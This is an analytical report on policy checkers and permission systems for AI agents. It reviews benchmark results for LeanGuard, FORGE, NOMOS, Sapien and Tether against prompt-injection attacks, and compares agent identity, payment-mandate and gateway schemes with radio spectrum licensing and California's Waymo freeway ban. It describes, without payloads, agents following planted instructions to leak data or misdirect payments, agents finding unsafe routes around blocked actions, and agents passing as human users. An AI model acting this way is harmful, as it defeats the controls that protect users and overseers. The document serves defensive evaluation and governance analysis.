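Supporters of machine-checked rules can reply that a vague rule only needs a good measurable proxy. Regulators replaced the vague phrase "harmful interference" with thresholds. A bank could likewise replace "do no harm to the customer" with three rules: charge no more than the quoted price, get confirmation before closing an account, and keep complaints below one in a thousand conversations. A checker can enforce the first two, and the bank can measure the third afterwards.

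This is often the best option, but engineers had measurements connecting the radar thresholds to the harm, and the bank has none for its proxies. An agent could obey the first two rules while selling customers insurance they can never use. It could also reduce complaints by making it harder to complain, much as some 5 GHz devices detected the certification signal but missed real radar.

Measuring a proxy can also produce false positives. When Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secret reasons through its scheduling offers, their first analysis found a statistically significant signal because the program was counting a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. The raw outputs showed that the model had offered the same times in both conditions. After correcting the analysis, they found no leaks in 80 trials.

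Rules about individual actions are proxies for a good outcome. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, concludes that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a series of safe actions completes the whole task safely. It also reports that agents sometimes find another unsafe route after a checker blocks the direct one.

Radio regulators kept the vague rule alongside the thresholds, so an FCC official can still order an unlicensed device off the air even if it meets every technical limit. A bank could similarly authorise staff to stop an agent that harms a customer, even if it obeys every written rule.

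## How well do policy checkers hold AI agents to their rules?

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard, their checker written in Lean, on τ²-bench. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a second language model plays the customer. Five small models from the Qwen family each attempted 278 tasks. The agents executed at least 33 tool calls that LeanGuard's rules forbid when they ran without it, and none when they ran with it. Most of the forbidden calls broke the rules because the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as identifying the customer, or because an order or account was in the wrong state.

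This result shows that the checker applied its policy correctly. A company also needs to know whether the policy covers the harm and whether the agent can still do its job.

LeanGuard's design guaranteed zero violations, because a tool runs only after the rules approve the call, and the researchers used the same rules to count violations. The test mainly confirmed that the surrounding software worked, since none of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped took effect. The figure of 33 is a minimum, because the researchers could not tell from the recordings whether a customer had consented to a change.

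To find out what the rules missed, the team had a language model compare the conversations with the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it, although LeanGuard had approved every call in the second group. Some flags were the model's mistakes, such as objections to 18 roaming activations for phones that were abroad. Others revealed real gaps in the rules, such as the lack of a LeanGuard rule to stop agents from handing customers over to a human too early, which they sometimes did.

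The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 70.9% when each refusal named the broken rule, and 68.9% when refusals gave no reason. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

The same team also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in fields such as finance and medicine. When attackers gave the agent a malicious instruction directly, they succeeded in 57.9% of cases without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. When they planted the instruction in material the agent read, LeanGuard cut their success rate from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had set up LeanGuard to let agents read records but not change them, so it blocked legitimate bookings, trades and emails along with malicious ones. It also blocked patient registration in the medical tests, which caused about half of the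 failures on tasks that agents had completed without LeanGuard.

The telecom tests are more informative because harmless tasks there rarely required a change. Direct attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases instead of 55.1%, and agents still completed about 75% of their tasks.

### Results from other checkers

Several teams have used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work or the messaging service Slack, and plants malicious instructions in the material it reads. The table shows some of their results alongside LeanGuard's. In the AgentDojo and DTap rows, harm means the share of attacks that succeeded. In the τ²-bench rows, it means the share of the agent's changes, such as refunds and cancellations, that broke the policy.

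| Checker | Test | Agent's model | Harm without and with checker | Tasks completed without and with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | DTap, direct attacks | Five Qwen models | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, all four areas | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, Slack | Gemma 4 26B | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
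| NOMOS | τ²-bench, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS | τ²-bench, shop | Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

In every row, the checker sharply reduced the harm, but its effect on ordinary work ranged from a small gain to near-total failure. The rows are not a ranking because the models, policies and attacks differ.

### How reliably the checkers applied their policies

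Blocking forbidden actions was the easiest part for all of these systems. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-4.1-mini a document with planted instructions to send out top-secret merger plans. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

Another test of FORGE used a group of agents that look up drug side effects in a US government database. Each agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval before using the database. Without FORGE, agents broke this rule 40 times in 15 trials, and with FORGE they never did. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

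In 122 of the 288 runs in NOMOS's banking test, the agent followed the planted instruction far enough to try to make a call with the attacker's account number or password. NOMOS refused the call in all 122. These runs should be counted separately because an attack can also fail when the model ignores it, which is not evidence that the checker works.

The researchers who build a checker usually also write the rules for scoring it, which can hide mistakes. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this by counting violations with a separate set of rules they wrote by hand. On the airline tasks, the hand-written rules blocked all 228 calls that NOMOS's rules blocked. But both sets wrongly blocked cabin upgrades on basic-economy tickets, which the airline allows even though it forbids changing the flights. The error surfaced only when another language model judged a sample of the blocked calls against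 the full policy.

### Harm that the rules did not cover

NOMOS let 40 forbidden changes through in the simulated shop. Of these, 21 broke requirements that NOMOS had no rule for, either the limit on where a refund may go or the ban on exchanging an item for the same item. Another 14 lacked proper confirmation, and NOMOS let most of them through because its confirmation rule did not apply to the tool that edits a customer's address.

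The hand-written scoring rules originally missed the same two requirements. Adding them raised the measured violation rate with NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. A low violation rate therefore depends partly on how thorough the scoring rules are.

Translation from ordinary language causes a different kind of gap, in which the rule exists but does nothing. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks that NOMOS runs on its machine-translated rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. In an early set of Slack rules, one rule looked for a field called "recipient", which the tools it guarded did not have, so it never blocked anything and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After an automatic repair, no attacks succeeded, but the repaired rule also blocked much more legitimate work, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed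 fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

A policy can also permit a harmful action. NOMOS's banking policy let the agent pay anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone in that history whom the user had not asked it to pay. AgentDojo did not count these runs as successful attacks because the money did not go to the attacker, but the user still lost it.

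Agents can cause harm through what they write as well as through tool calls. In all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the harm was in the agent's text, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and LeanGuard had approved no call that changed anything. In customer-service and travel tests that scored only the agent's words, attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

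Tiffany and colleagues measured coverage more directly when they tested Sapien, which writes a new policy for each task. They assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent and asked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This separates the policy's protection from the model's own resistance to attack. They compared Sapien with a simple list of the tools that each task needs:

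| Benchmark | Attacks that the tool list ruled out | Attacks that Sapien ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks with each of four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon consists of longer tasks across 32 applications, and the team designed its attacks to use the same tools as the user's task, so a list of tools is of little use there. For example, an agent might have to compile interview feedback into a file, while the attacker wants it to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation. The agent uses the same tool to write to the same file in either case, and only the words differ. On each benchmark, over 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning in this way, so better rules about tools and file names would not stop them.

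### Tools that can do almost anything

A payment request includes the recipient and the amount, but a request to run a program does not show what the program will do. Tiffany and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing Toolathlon's tool for running Python code from every agent in the comparison. They also required Sapien's policies to restrict which commands an agent could type.

LeanGuard refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine. It refused 5,792 such calls on DTap, nearly half of them general commands to the operating system. This is safe, but about 2,300 of the refused calls came from agents doing harmless tasks. Such a refusal was the first obstacle in only 67 of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents could no longer complete with LeanGuard, because its other restrictions usually stopped the agents earlier.

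Tether instead runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and checks the effects. Sistla and colleagues tested it by replaying recordings of agents doing software and system-administration work, some of which also contained a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and raised a false alarm in 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%).

Those figures come from favourable conditions. The team counted only recordings whose actions Tether can interpret, and had revised the policy after trying earlier versions on recordings from the benchmarks. A policy not adjusted this way would probably do worse on unfamiliar work.

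Fifty of the false alarms came from edits to protected files that the user had not requested, such as changes made while installing software. Another 17 came from commands that opened files marked secret, such as a search through the whole disk. Tether treated the agent as having read the contents of these files, even if the search had found nothing in them.

Tether cannot track what happens inside a database or a background program, so it can only block these or ask the user. Sistla and colleagues also found that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a person or another model to read the content. If an agent is allowed to edit a program, a checker that tracks only which file changed may not be able to distinguish a harmful edit from a useful one.

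### The effect on ordinary work

A checker can improve an agent's results when breaking a rule also makes the task fail. Palumbo and colleagues ran τ²-bench with three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the FORGE checker, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE had refused an action. After a refusal, the agent often found a permitted way to finish.

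Part of such a gain may come from the choice of tasks. Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B, another company's model, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with NOMOS. With NOMOS, the agent succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 calls to tools that change a booking or account, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the successful runs. Many of these simulated customers evidently ask for something the airline should refuse, and a checker that stops the agent from acting does well on those requests. Most real customers probably ask for things the airline allows, so an airline should expect a smaller benefit.

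On AgentDojo the checkers usually cost something, and the policy mattered more than the software that enforced it. Palumbo and colleagues tried two policies in FORGE. The stricter one blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. The other examined whether the user had asked for the particular action and where its details came from. The comparison also included a simple filter, in which a model chooses the permitted tools before the task begins:

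| Protection | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, with the tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| The same, with FORGE's strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| The same, with FORGE's more selective policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The selective policy is the better of FORGE's two, since it allowed almost twice as much work with similar protection. Choosing between it and the filter is harder. A company whose agent only drafts documents might accept 3.1% of attacks succeeding to get more work done, while a bank probably would not.

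NOMOS reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by between 5 percentage points, in travel, and 76, in Slack. Its rules block actions involving any person, address or web page that the user did not name. Users in the banking tasks usually name the person they want to pay, but Slack users often ask the agent to read a message and act on whatever it finds there. The planted instructions also rely on the agent acting on what it reads.

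Sapien fits its policy to the user's request, and it reduced task completion much less. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. On 20 of the longer Toolathlon tasks, four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. Some tasks failed because the model that writes the policy has to predict what the agent will find. In one case, the policy named the hotel "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so Sapien refused a correct booking.

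### Delay and the work of writing policies

Checking a fixed rule takes almost no time. NOMOS needed about 3 microseconds per decision, and FORGE typically needed less than a millisecond. SRI's radio checker averaged 5 milliseconds in 2007. On τ²-bench, FORGE added less than 7% to the time of a task and less than 4% to its cost.

Delays become noticeable when a checker calls a language model. Sapien increased the average time for a long Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds, and spent 148 seconds writing the policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues also tested a design in which a model reads the conversation before each change. It matched NOMOS's success rate on the airline tasks but took 74% longer.

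How much of people's time this takes is less clear, because the teams mostly describe the work without giving hours. NOMOS's translation of the airline policy took 40 calls to a language model, which cost nothing on the team's own computers and $1.02 with a larger commercial model. Agents did about as well under either translation as under 16 handwritten rules. But a person first had to list the conditions that the translated rules could use, 34 in total across three kinds of business. For DTap, Sankar's team had to review descriptions of 199 tools so that LeanGuard could determine what each call would change.

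Tether's policy has 24 rules and lists of exceptions. Its developers wrote it over repeated rounds of testing, with help from a language model. They note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took specialists about five years. An agent's policy may be simpler, but a company will have to revise it whenever its tools or rules change.

### Tests by other teams

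Most of these results come from the people who built the checkers, but two other teams have also tested Progent, a research system that limits each tool call. Its developers reported that policies written by a language model cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and reduced task success by 3 points. When Yu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and task success dropped by almost 17 points. Sankar and colleagues found no significant effect on rule-breaking in customer service. These tests do not refute the original result, because both teams were promoting a competing system and a weaker model may write worse policies, but they suggest that a checker's published performance may not hold for a different model or kind of work.

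Tests of commercial products are scarcer still. Sistla and colleagues came closest by testing an open-source implementation of Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. On the recordings they used for Tether, this implementation blocked 91.6% of harmful runs and stopped 9.7% of harmless ones. When they gave it Tether's policy to read, it blocked 89.2% and stopped 3.5%, raising fewer false alarms than Tether. Its verdict on the same run could change between attempts. The comparison favours Tether because it left out the runs that Tether cannot interpret, and the researchers work mainly for Google, which competes with Anthropic. They could not test AWS's Dogwood with its accompanying sandbox in the same way, because the sandbox does not run ordinary Linux programs.

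### From small models to today's strongest agents

LeanGuard's tests used models from one family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and NOMOS's main tests used a model of similar size. FORGE's customer-service tests used much stronger models, but its AgentDojo results come from GPT-4o, which is now old. Sapien's tests are the most current and include Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though developers have since released stronger models.

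The evidence that checkers apply their rules correctly should carry over well to other models. A rule against refunds above $500 produces the same result whichever model requests the refund. When Yu and colleagues moved their airline rules unchanged from Gemma to Llama, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. This assumes that every action passes through the checker and that the checker's facts are correct.

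Coverage is harder to predict because a more capable agent can attempt more kinds of work and find more ways to do it, including some that the policy's author did not think of. Greater ability also did not reliably make agents safer in the tests. In DTap, direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest Qwen model, 74.4% against one about eleven times larger, and 40.3% against the largest and newest. Sapien's analysis is more useful here because it does not depend on the agent resisting attacks. But Sapien's team used Gemini 3.8 Flash and human review to look for harmful sequences that the policies allowed, and a stronger model might find some that they missed.

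Stronger agents may lose less work to a checker if they are better at finding a permitted alternative. On Toolathlon, agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash found a permitted call within one retry after 84% of Sapien's refusals. On AgentDojo, where tasks could often be finished in only one way, 31% of refused calls led to a permitted one.

Simulations also contain far more attacks than most companies will face, which makes false alarms seem less important than they are. If one in every 1,000 runs of a company's coding agent were harmful, and Tether performed as well as it did in the test, it would stop about 47 harmless runs for every harmful one.

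## Who could give AI agents permission to act, and withdraw it?

A policy checker usually belongs to the company that runs the agent. A website or bank that deals with the agent cannot tell whether a checker exists or which rules it applies. In the CBRS band, the navy does not have to trust each base station's owner, because an outside database gives permission and takes it away. A similar service for AI agents would need at least five things:

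| Need | How CBRS meets it | What an agent service would need |
|---|---|---|
| An identity | FCC identifier and serial number | Proof of whose agent is asking |
| A trustworthy account of the situation | Location, often signed by an installer | Proof of what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do |
| A view of everyone's use | Databases exchange their records | A count of all agents' requests to the same shop |
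| Short-lived permission | Four minutes near the coast, six hours elsewhere | Permission that ends soon after the task should |
| Withdrawal | The station has 60 seconds to obey an instruction to stop | A way to stop a hijacked agent wherever it is active |

Several separate systems meet some of these needs in late 2026. The two most developed cover identity on the web and spending.

### Signed identities on the web

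Most agents that identify themselves to websites use a name in the request, which anyone can copy, or their network address. Addresses are hard to interpret because many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests instead. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. In September 2026, their proposal was still a draft in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

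Suppose a price-comparison agent is about to request a page from a shoe shop. Its operator has created a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a standard address on its own website. The agent signs the request with the private key, then adds the signature, a list of what the signature covers with its start and expiry times, and the address of the public key.

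The shop's server fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the shop can record the visit under the operator's address and apply its own rule, such as a maximum of 20 requests a minute. If the request is unsigned, the shop can refuse it and ask for a signature.

The shop can now verify a name, but Meunier and Major explain that a valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A banned operator can set up a new address and return under another name. The draft is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

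The signature also permits more than a CBRS grant does. In its simplest form, it covers only the name of the shop's website, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it for any page there until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can limit the signature to one page, but they don't have to.

A single website can withdraw permission immediately by blocking the operator's address, but withdrawing it everywhere is much harder. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its own website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies, which they may keep for a day in the draft's example. The draft also provides no way for one site to warn another about an agent.

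CBRS stations must stop when they lose contact with their database, but under the web draft, a site that cannot reach an operator's list of keys must keep its existing copy. Otherwise, a fault on the operator's server would lock the operator's agents out of every site at once.

### Site rules and agent registries

Websites already publish rules for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, which names particular crawlers and lists the pages they should avoid. Crawlers can ignore the file, and a crawler banned by name can use another name. A signature tied to a web domain would at least let the site confirm that a visitor using a well-known crawler's name comes from that crawler's operator.

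A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a machine-readable card on which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card resembles a CBRS registration and has a similar weakness, because its accuracy depends on the operator. A site can check the stated request rate against the agent's actual requests, but it can't easily verify the purpose, since an agent that collects pages for a search engine may behave just like one that collects them to copy the site.

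### One purchase under a spending mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a user give an agent limited permission to spend money. The user signs a mandate, a machine-readable statement of what the agent may buy and on what terms. An open mandate sets the limits in advance, and a closed mandate covers one finished purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition shoes while its user is away:

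1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One names the shoes and the shop, and the other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model, shows the terms to the user. The user confirms them, for example with a face scan, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
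3. The agent finds the shoes for $199. The shop sends it a signed checkout that lists the item and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's checkout, which would no longer match if someone changed the item or the price.
5. The company that holds the user's card details compares the payment with the user's limits. The amount and the shop are both within them, so it issues a payment token.
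6. The shop checks that the user approved these shoes, then starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The agent receives a receipt for the order and another for the payment.

The purchase would fail at the fifth step if it cost $210. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to do all these checks, even when a company uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

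The evidence here is better than in most radio databases because the limit comes from the user and the price from the shop, and the agent cannot alter either without breaking a signature. If a web page contains planted instructions to buy a gift card from a fraudster, the agent may try to buy it, but the purchase will not match the mandate. The second step is the weak point because the agent drafts the terms, and a user who confirms them without reading may sign for something they did not ask for.

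AP2 also has to prevent an agent from using one mandate twice. The specification forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. This rule relies on the agent to comply, although the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that holds the card details could refuse the second purchase if it keeps a record of the mandates it has accepted. It needs similar records for repeated payments, because a mandate can allow, for example, one payment a month for a year within a total budget of $1,000.

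Permission can end before a mandate expires, because the bank that issued the card can decline any payment. The bank, the shop or another company involved can also require the user to confirm the purchase in person.

However, a mandate protects the buyer, whereas a CBRS grant protects other users of the band. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If 50,000 people give their agents that instruction, every agent has valid permission, but the agents may still overwhelm the ticket website because the mandates don't take into account how many other agents are acting.

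### Gateways inside companies

A company that controls both its agents and their tools can meet more of the five needs. AWS's AgentCore gateway lets a company set its rules once for all the agents and tools that use it. The gateway reads the user's identity from a login token and logs every decision for later audits. Each permission covers a single call, so an administrator can stop the next payment from any of these agents by adding a rule that forbids payments.

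This authority does not extend beyond the company. The gateway does not count other companies' requests to a supplier's website, and the supplier cannot see the gateway's log, so it has to trust the company's word.

NIST, which developed the CBRS tests, began to examine agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for a project on the subject. The project would demonstrate existing commercial products inside organisations and produce a practical guide, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The plan drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's NIST talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). A guide may help companies configure their gateways, but it would not give NIST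 the power to admit or exclude agents, which the FCC has over radios.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

Driverless cars are the clearest case of software that already needs a regulator's permission to act in a shared space. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the permit covers only particular areas. In November 2025 the DMV extended the permit beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo still needed approval from a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, before it could carry passengers in San Diego.

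New state rules followed in April 2026. They let the California DMV restrict a company's cars by location, speed, weather or fleet size without cancelling its whole permit (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The DMV used this kind of restriction on 11 November 2026, when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered work zones, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions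 in the construction zone.

The DMV had tried milder measures first. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that restrictions and corrections followed after Waymo's cars entered work zones on 18 May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo paused its freeway rides that month. In June the company filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed the rides later in the year. The problem returned after the company had tried to correct it, as happened with some internet providers near the San Juan radar.

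The ban covers commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo's taxis still run on ordinary California streets, and the company can test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To regain permission in California, Waymo must show that its cars reliably recognise construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

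The case is encouraging because the regulator could withdraw one kind of permission and leave the rest in place. But the withdrawal took six days from the first November incident, while a CBRS database has 300 seconds to clear a channel. The DMV also had to close every freeway in the state to the cars to keep them out of a small number of work zones, because permission by type of road covers open and closed lanes alike.

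California's emergency rule is closer to the radio model. Local officials can declare a temporary zone around a fire or similar incident, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Road crews could in principle register their closures too, much as theatres register wireless microphones. Cars would then avoid the registered work zones but could still use the rest of the freeway. They would also have to recognise unregistered closures.

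### Should agents have a shared permission service?

A shared service could do two things that separate websites, banks and companies can't. It could count the requests that all agents send to a ticket website and make some of them wait. It could also withdraw a hijacked agent's permission everywhere at once, so each site wouldn't have to discover the hijacking itself.

Payment companies have a narrower reason to cooperate. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, warns that without a common standard there will be many incompatible schemes for agent payments, each with its own meaning and level of security. A common standard does not require a common service, since shops around the world could read the same kind of mandate while thousands of banks still decided which payments to allow.

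A shared service would also collect sensitive information. A CBRS database records where base stations are, but an equivalent database for agents could record what millions of people read, buy and ask about. AP2 limits this by giving the list of items to the shop, and the amount and payee to the companies that handle the payment. The agent may show each of them only the parts of an open mandate that the recipient needs to check. Similarly, a service that protects a ticket website needs a count of the waiting agents but no record of their users' other purchases. Surveillance is therefore a much worse problem for a service that judges each agent's whole behaviour than for one that counts requests to a single site.

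Failures are harder to avoid, because the short permissions that make withdrawal fast also make agents depend on the service staying online. If every agent had to renew its permission every four minutes, a five-minute outage would stop all of them, including those arranging medicines or paying wages. If permissions lasted a day, most agents would keep working through the outage, but a hijacked one could also continue for up to a day. An agent service could vary the period with the risk, as CBRS does, giving short permissions for large payments and long ones for reading public pages.

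Control of the service may also give some companies power over their competitors. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents prove their identity, and took over development of payment standards from Google's AP2 and a similar Mastercard system. It says the identity group's chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and the payments group's chairs from Visa and Mastercard. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The transfer ends Google's sole control of the standard, but Google and OpenAI sell agents themselves.

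In AP2, such power could come from control over lists of trusted providers. A mandate can carry the signature of the company that provides the agent, instead of the user's own, if that company is on such a list. A new company that cannot get onto the lists that large shops and banks use would have trouble selling its agent, however safe the agent is.

In the CBRS band, competition among several approved databases limits this kind of power. But those databases have to share their records, so an equivalent arrangement for agents would give more organizations access to the sensitive information. For most web use, these drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit. A shared counter at a few heavily used sites, or a common list of stolen keys, is easier to justify because neither requires a record of what people do.

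### Why would an agent ask?

A shared service is of little use if the agents most likely to cause harm never contact it. CBRS base stations request permission from a database because the FCC would not certify them otherwise, so ordinary buyers get a device that does so by default. Someone who wants to avoid the database has to alter the station or obtain illegal equipment, and investigators can still trace the transmitter by its signal.

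Running an AI agent requires no comparable step. Anyone can download an open model, connect it to a browser and send requests from a rented computer. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that effective controls have tended to focus on physical things, because knowledge and software are much harder to govern. Radio, which the study does not cover, fits this pattern because the FCC's rules work largely through equipment that somebody has to build and sell.

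An agent therefore asks only when whoever controls the thing it wants can refuse:

| Who needs permission | Who can refuse | What happens if they never ask |
|---|---|---|
| A CBRS base station | The database | A certified station stays silent |
| A web agent | Each website | The request still arrives, without a signature |
| A shopping agent | The shop, the card company or the bank | It gets no token, but may try to pay as if it were the user |
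| A company's agent | The company's gateway | The call fails if the tool accepts calls only from the gateway |
| A driverless taxi | The DMV | The company breaks the law with cars that police can see |

Driverless taxis are the closest parallel to radios. The California DMV's text for its rules bars a company from putting autonomous vehicles into service on public roads until the department approves a permit. A taxi company also has much to lose, because it cannot hide a fleet or easily start again under another name.

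Web agents have the weakest reason to ask for permission. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests are unsigned, and that a missing signature does not show whether a person or a program sent the request. A website that refused all unsigned requests would turn away nearly all its human visitors. Until the website can tell people from programs, an agent that uses its owner's browser, login and saved card number can avoid the permission system by passing as a human customer.

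## Could an AI agent be certified, and stay certified?

A CBRS database accepts a base station partly because the FCC has approved that model of station. A bank or shop might trust an agent more if an independent tester had approved it. But a radio usually has one manufacturer, which is responsible for the whole device. With an agent, one company may train the language model, another may sell the policy checker, and a third may write the policy and connect the tools.

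### Four things a certificate could cover

| What a certifier approves | Best available evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Proof that it rules out a stated bad outcome | Whether that outcome is the one the law or the company cares about |
| The checker | Machine-checked proof that its decisions match the policy | Whether the facts it receives are true |
| The model | Results of behavioural tests | What it does in situations nobody tested |
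| The deployed system | Trials of the model, checker and tools together | The effect of later changes to any part |

For a policy, a certifier could ask for proof that no sequence of actions leads to a stated bad outcome, which is the kind of proof Tether supports. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent using the network after reading a sensitive file.

Proving that a policy satisfies a law is much harder. Baracaldo does not count regulations such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as policies a machine can enforce, because people must first break them down into smaller rules. A certifier would have to judge that breakdown by reading it.

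The evidence for checkers is stronger because some, such as LeanGuard, come with a machine-checked proof. An inspector can also confirm that the proof is complete. Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Sankar and colleagues supply a script that rejects any result that depends on a "sorry".

Even a checker that has been proven correct depends on other software. Tether's guarantees hold only if the core of the operating system, the recorder of system requests, the temporary file system, the network filter and Lean itself all work correctly. They also depend on the code that works out what each command did, which the team tested by fuzzing (running it on large numbers of generated inputs). A certificate for Tether would rest partly on proof and partly on ordinary testing.

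Testing is the only way to certify a language model. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in 20. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails at most once in 100,000 requests, it would have to pass about 300,000 tests without a failure. Both calculations also assume that the tests resemble the agent's real work.

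A trial of the deployed system can reveal faults in how its parts work together, such as a browser that lets the agent get around its checker. The result applies only to the combination of model, checker, policy and tools that was tested.

### Who tests, and what happens after a failure

| Scheme | Who tests | Against what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the company that provides the system | The Act's requirements, with European standards to spell them out | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
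| White House accord | Auditors hired by each company | Controls that each company sets for itself | None announced |
| AIUC-1, a private certificate | Accredited private assessors | A private standard for AI agents | Loss of the certificate |
| Dario Amodei's proposal | Outside testers, some based inside AI companies | Risks from the most powerful models | The government could block risky training |

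The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to radio certification. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it serves certain purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. Providers do this check themselves for most of these purposes, but outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products.

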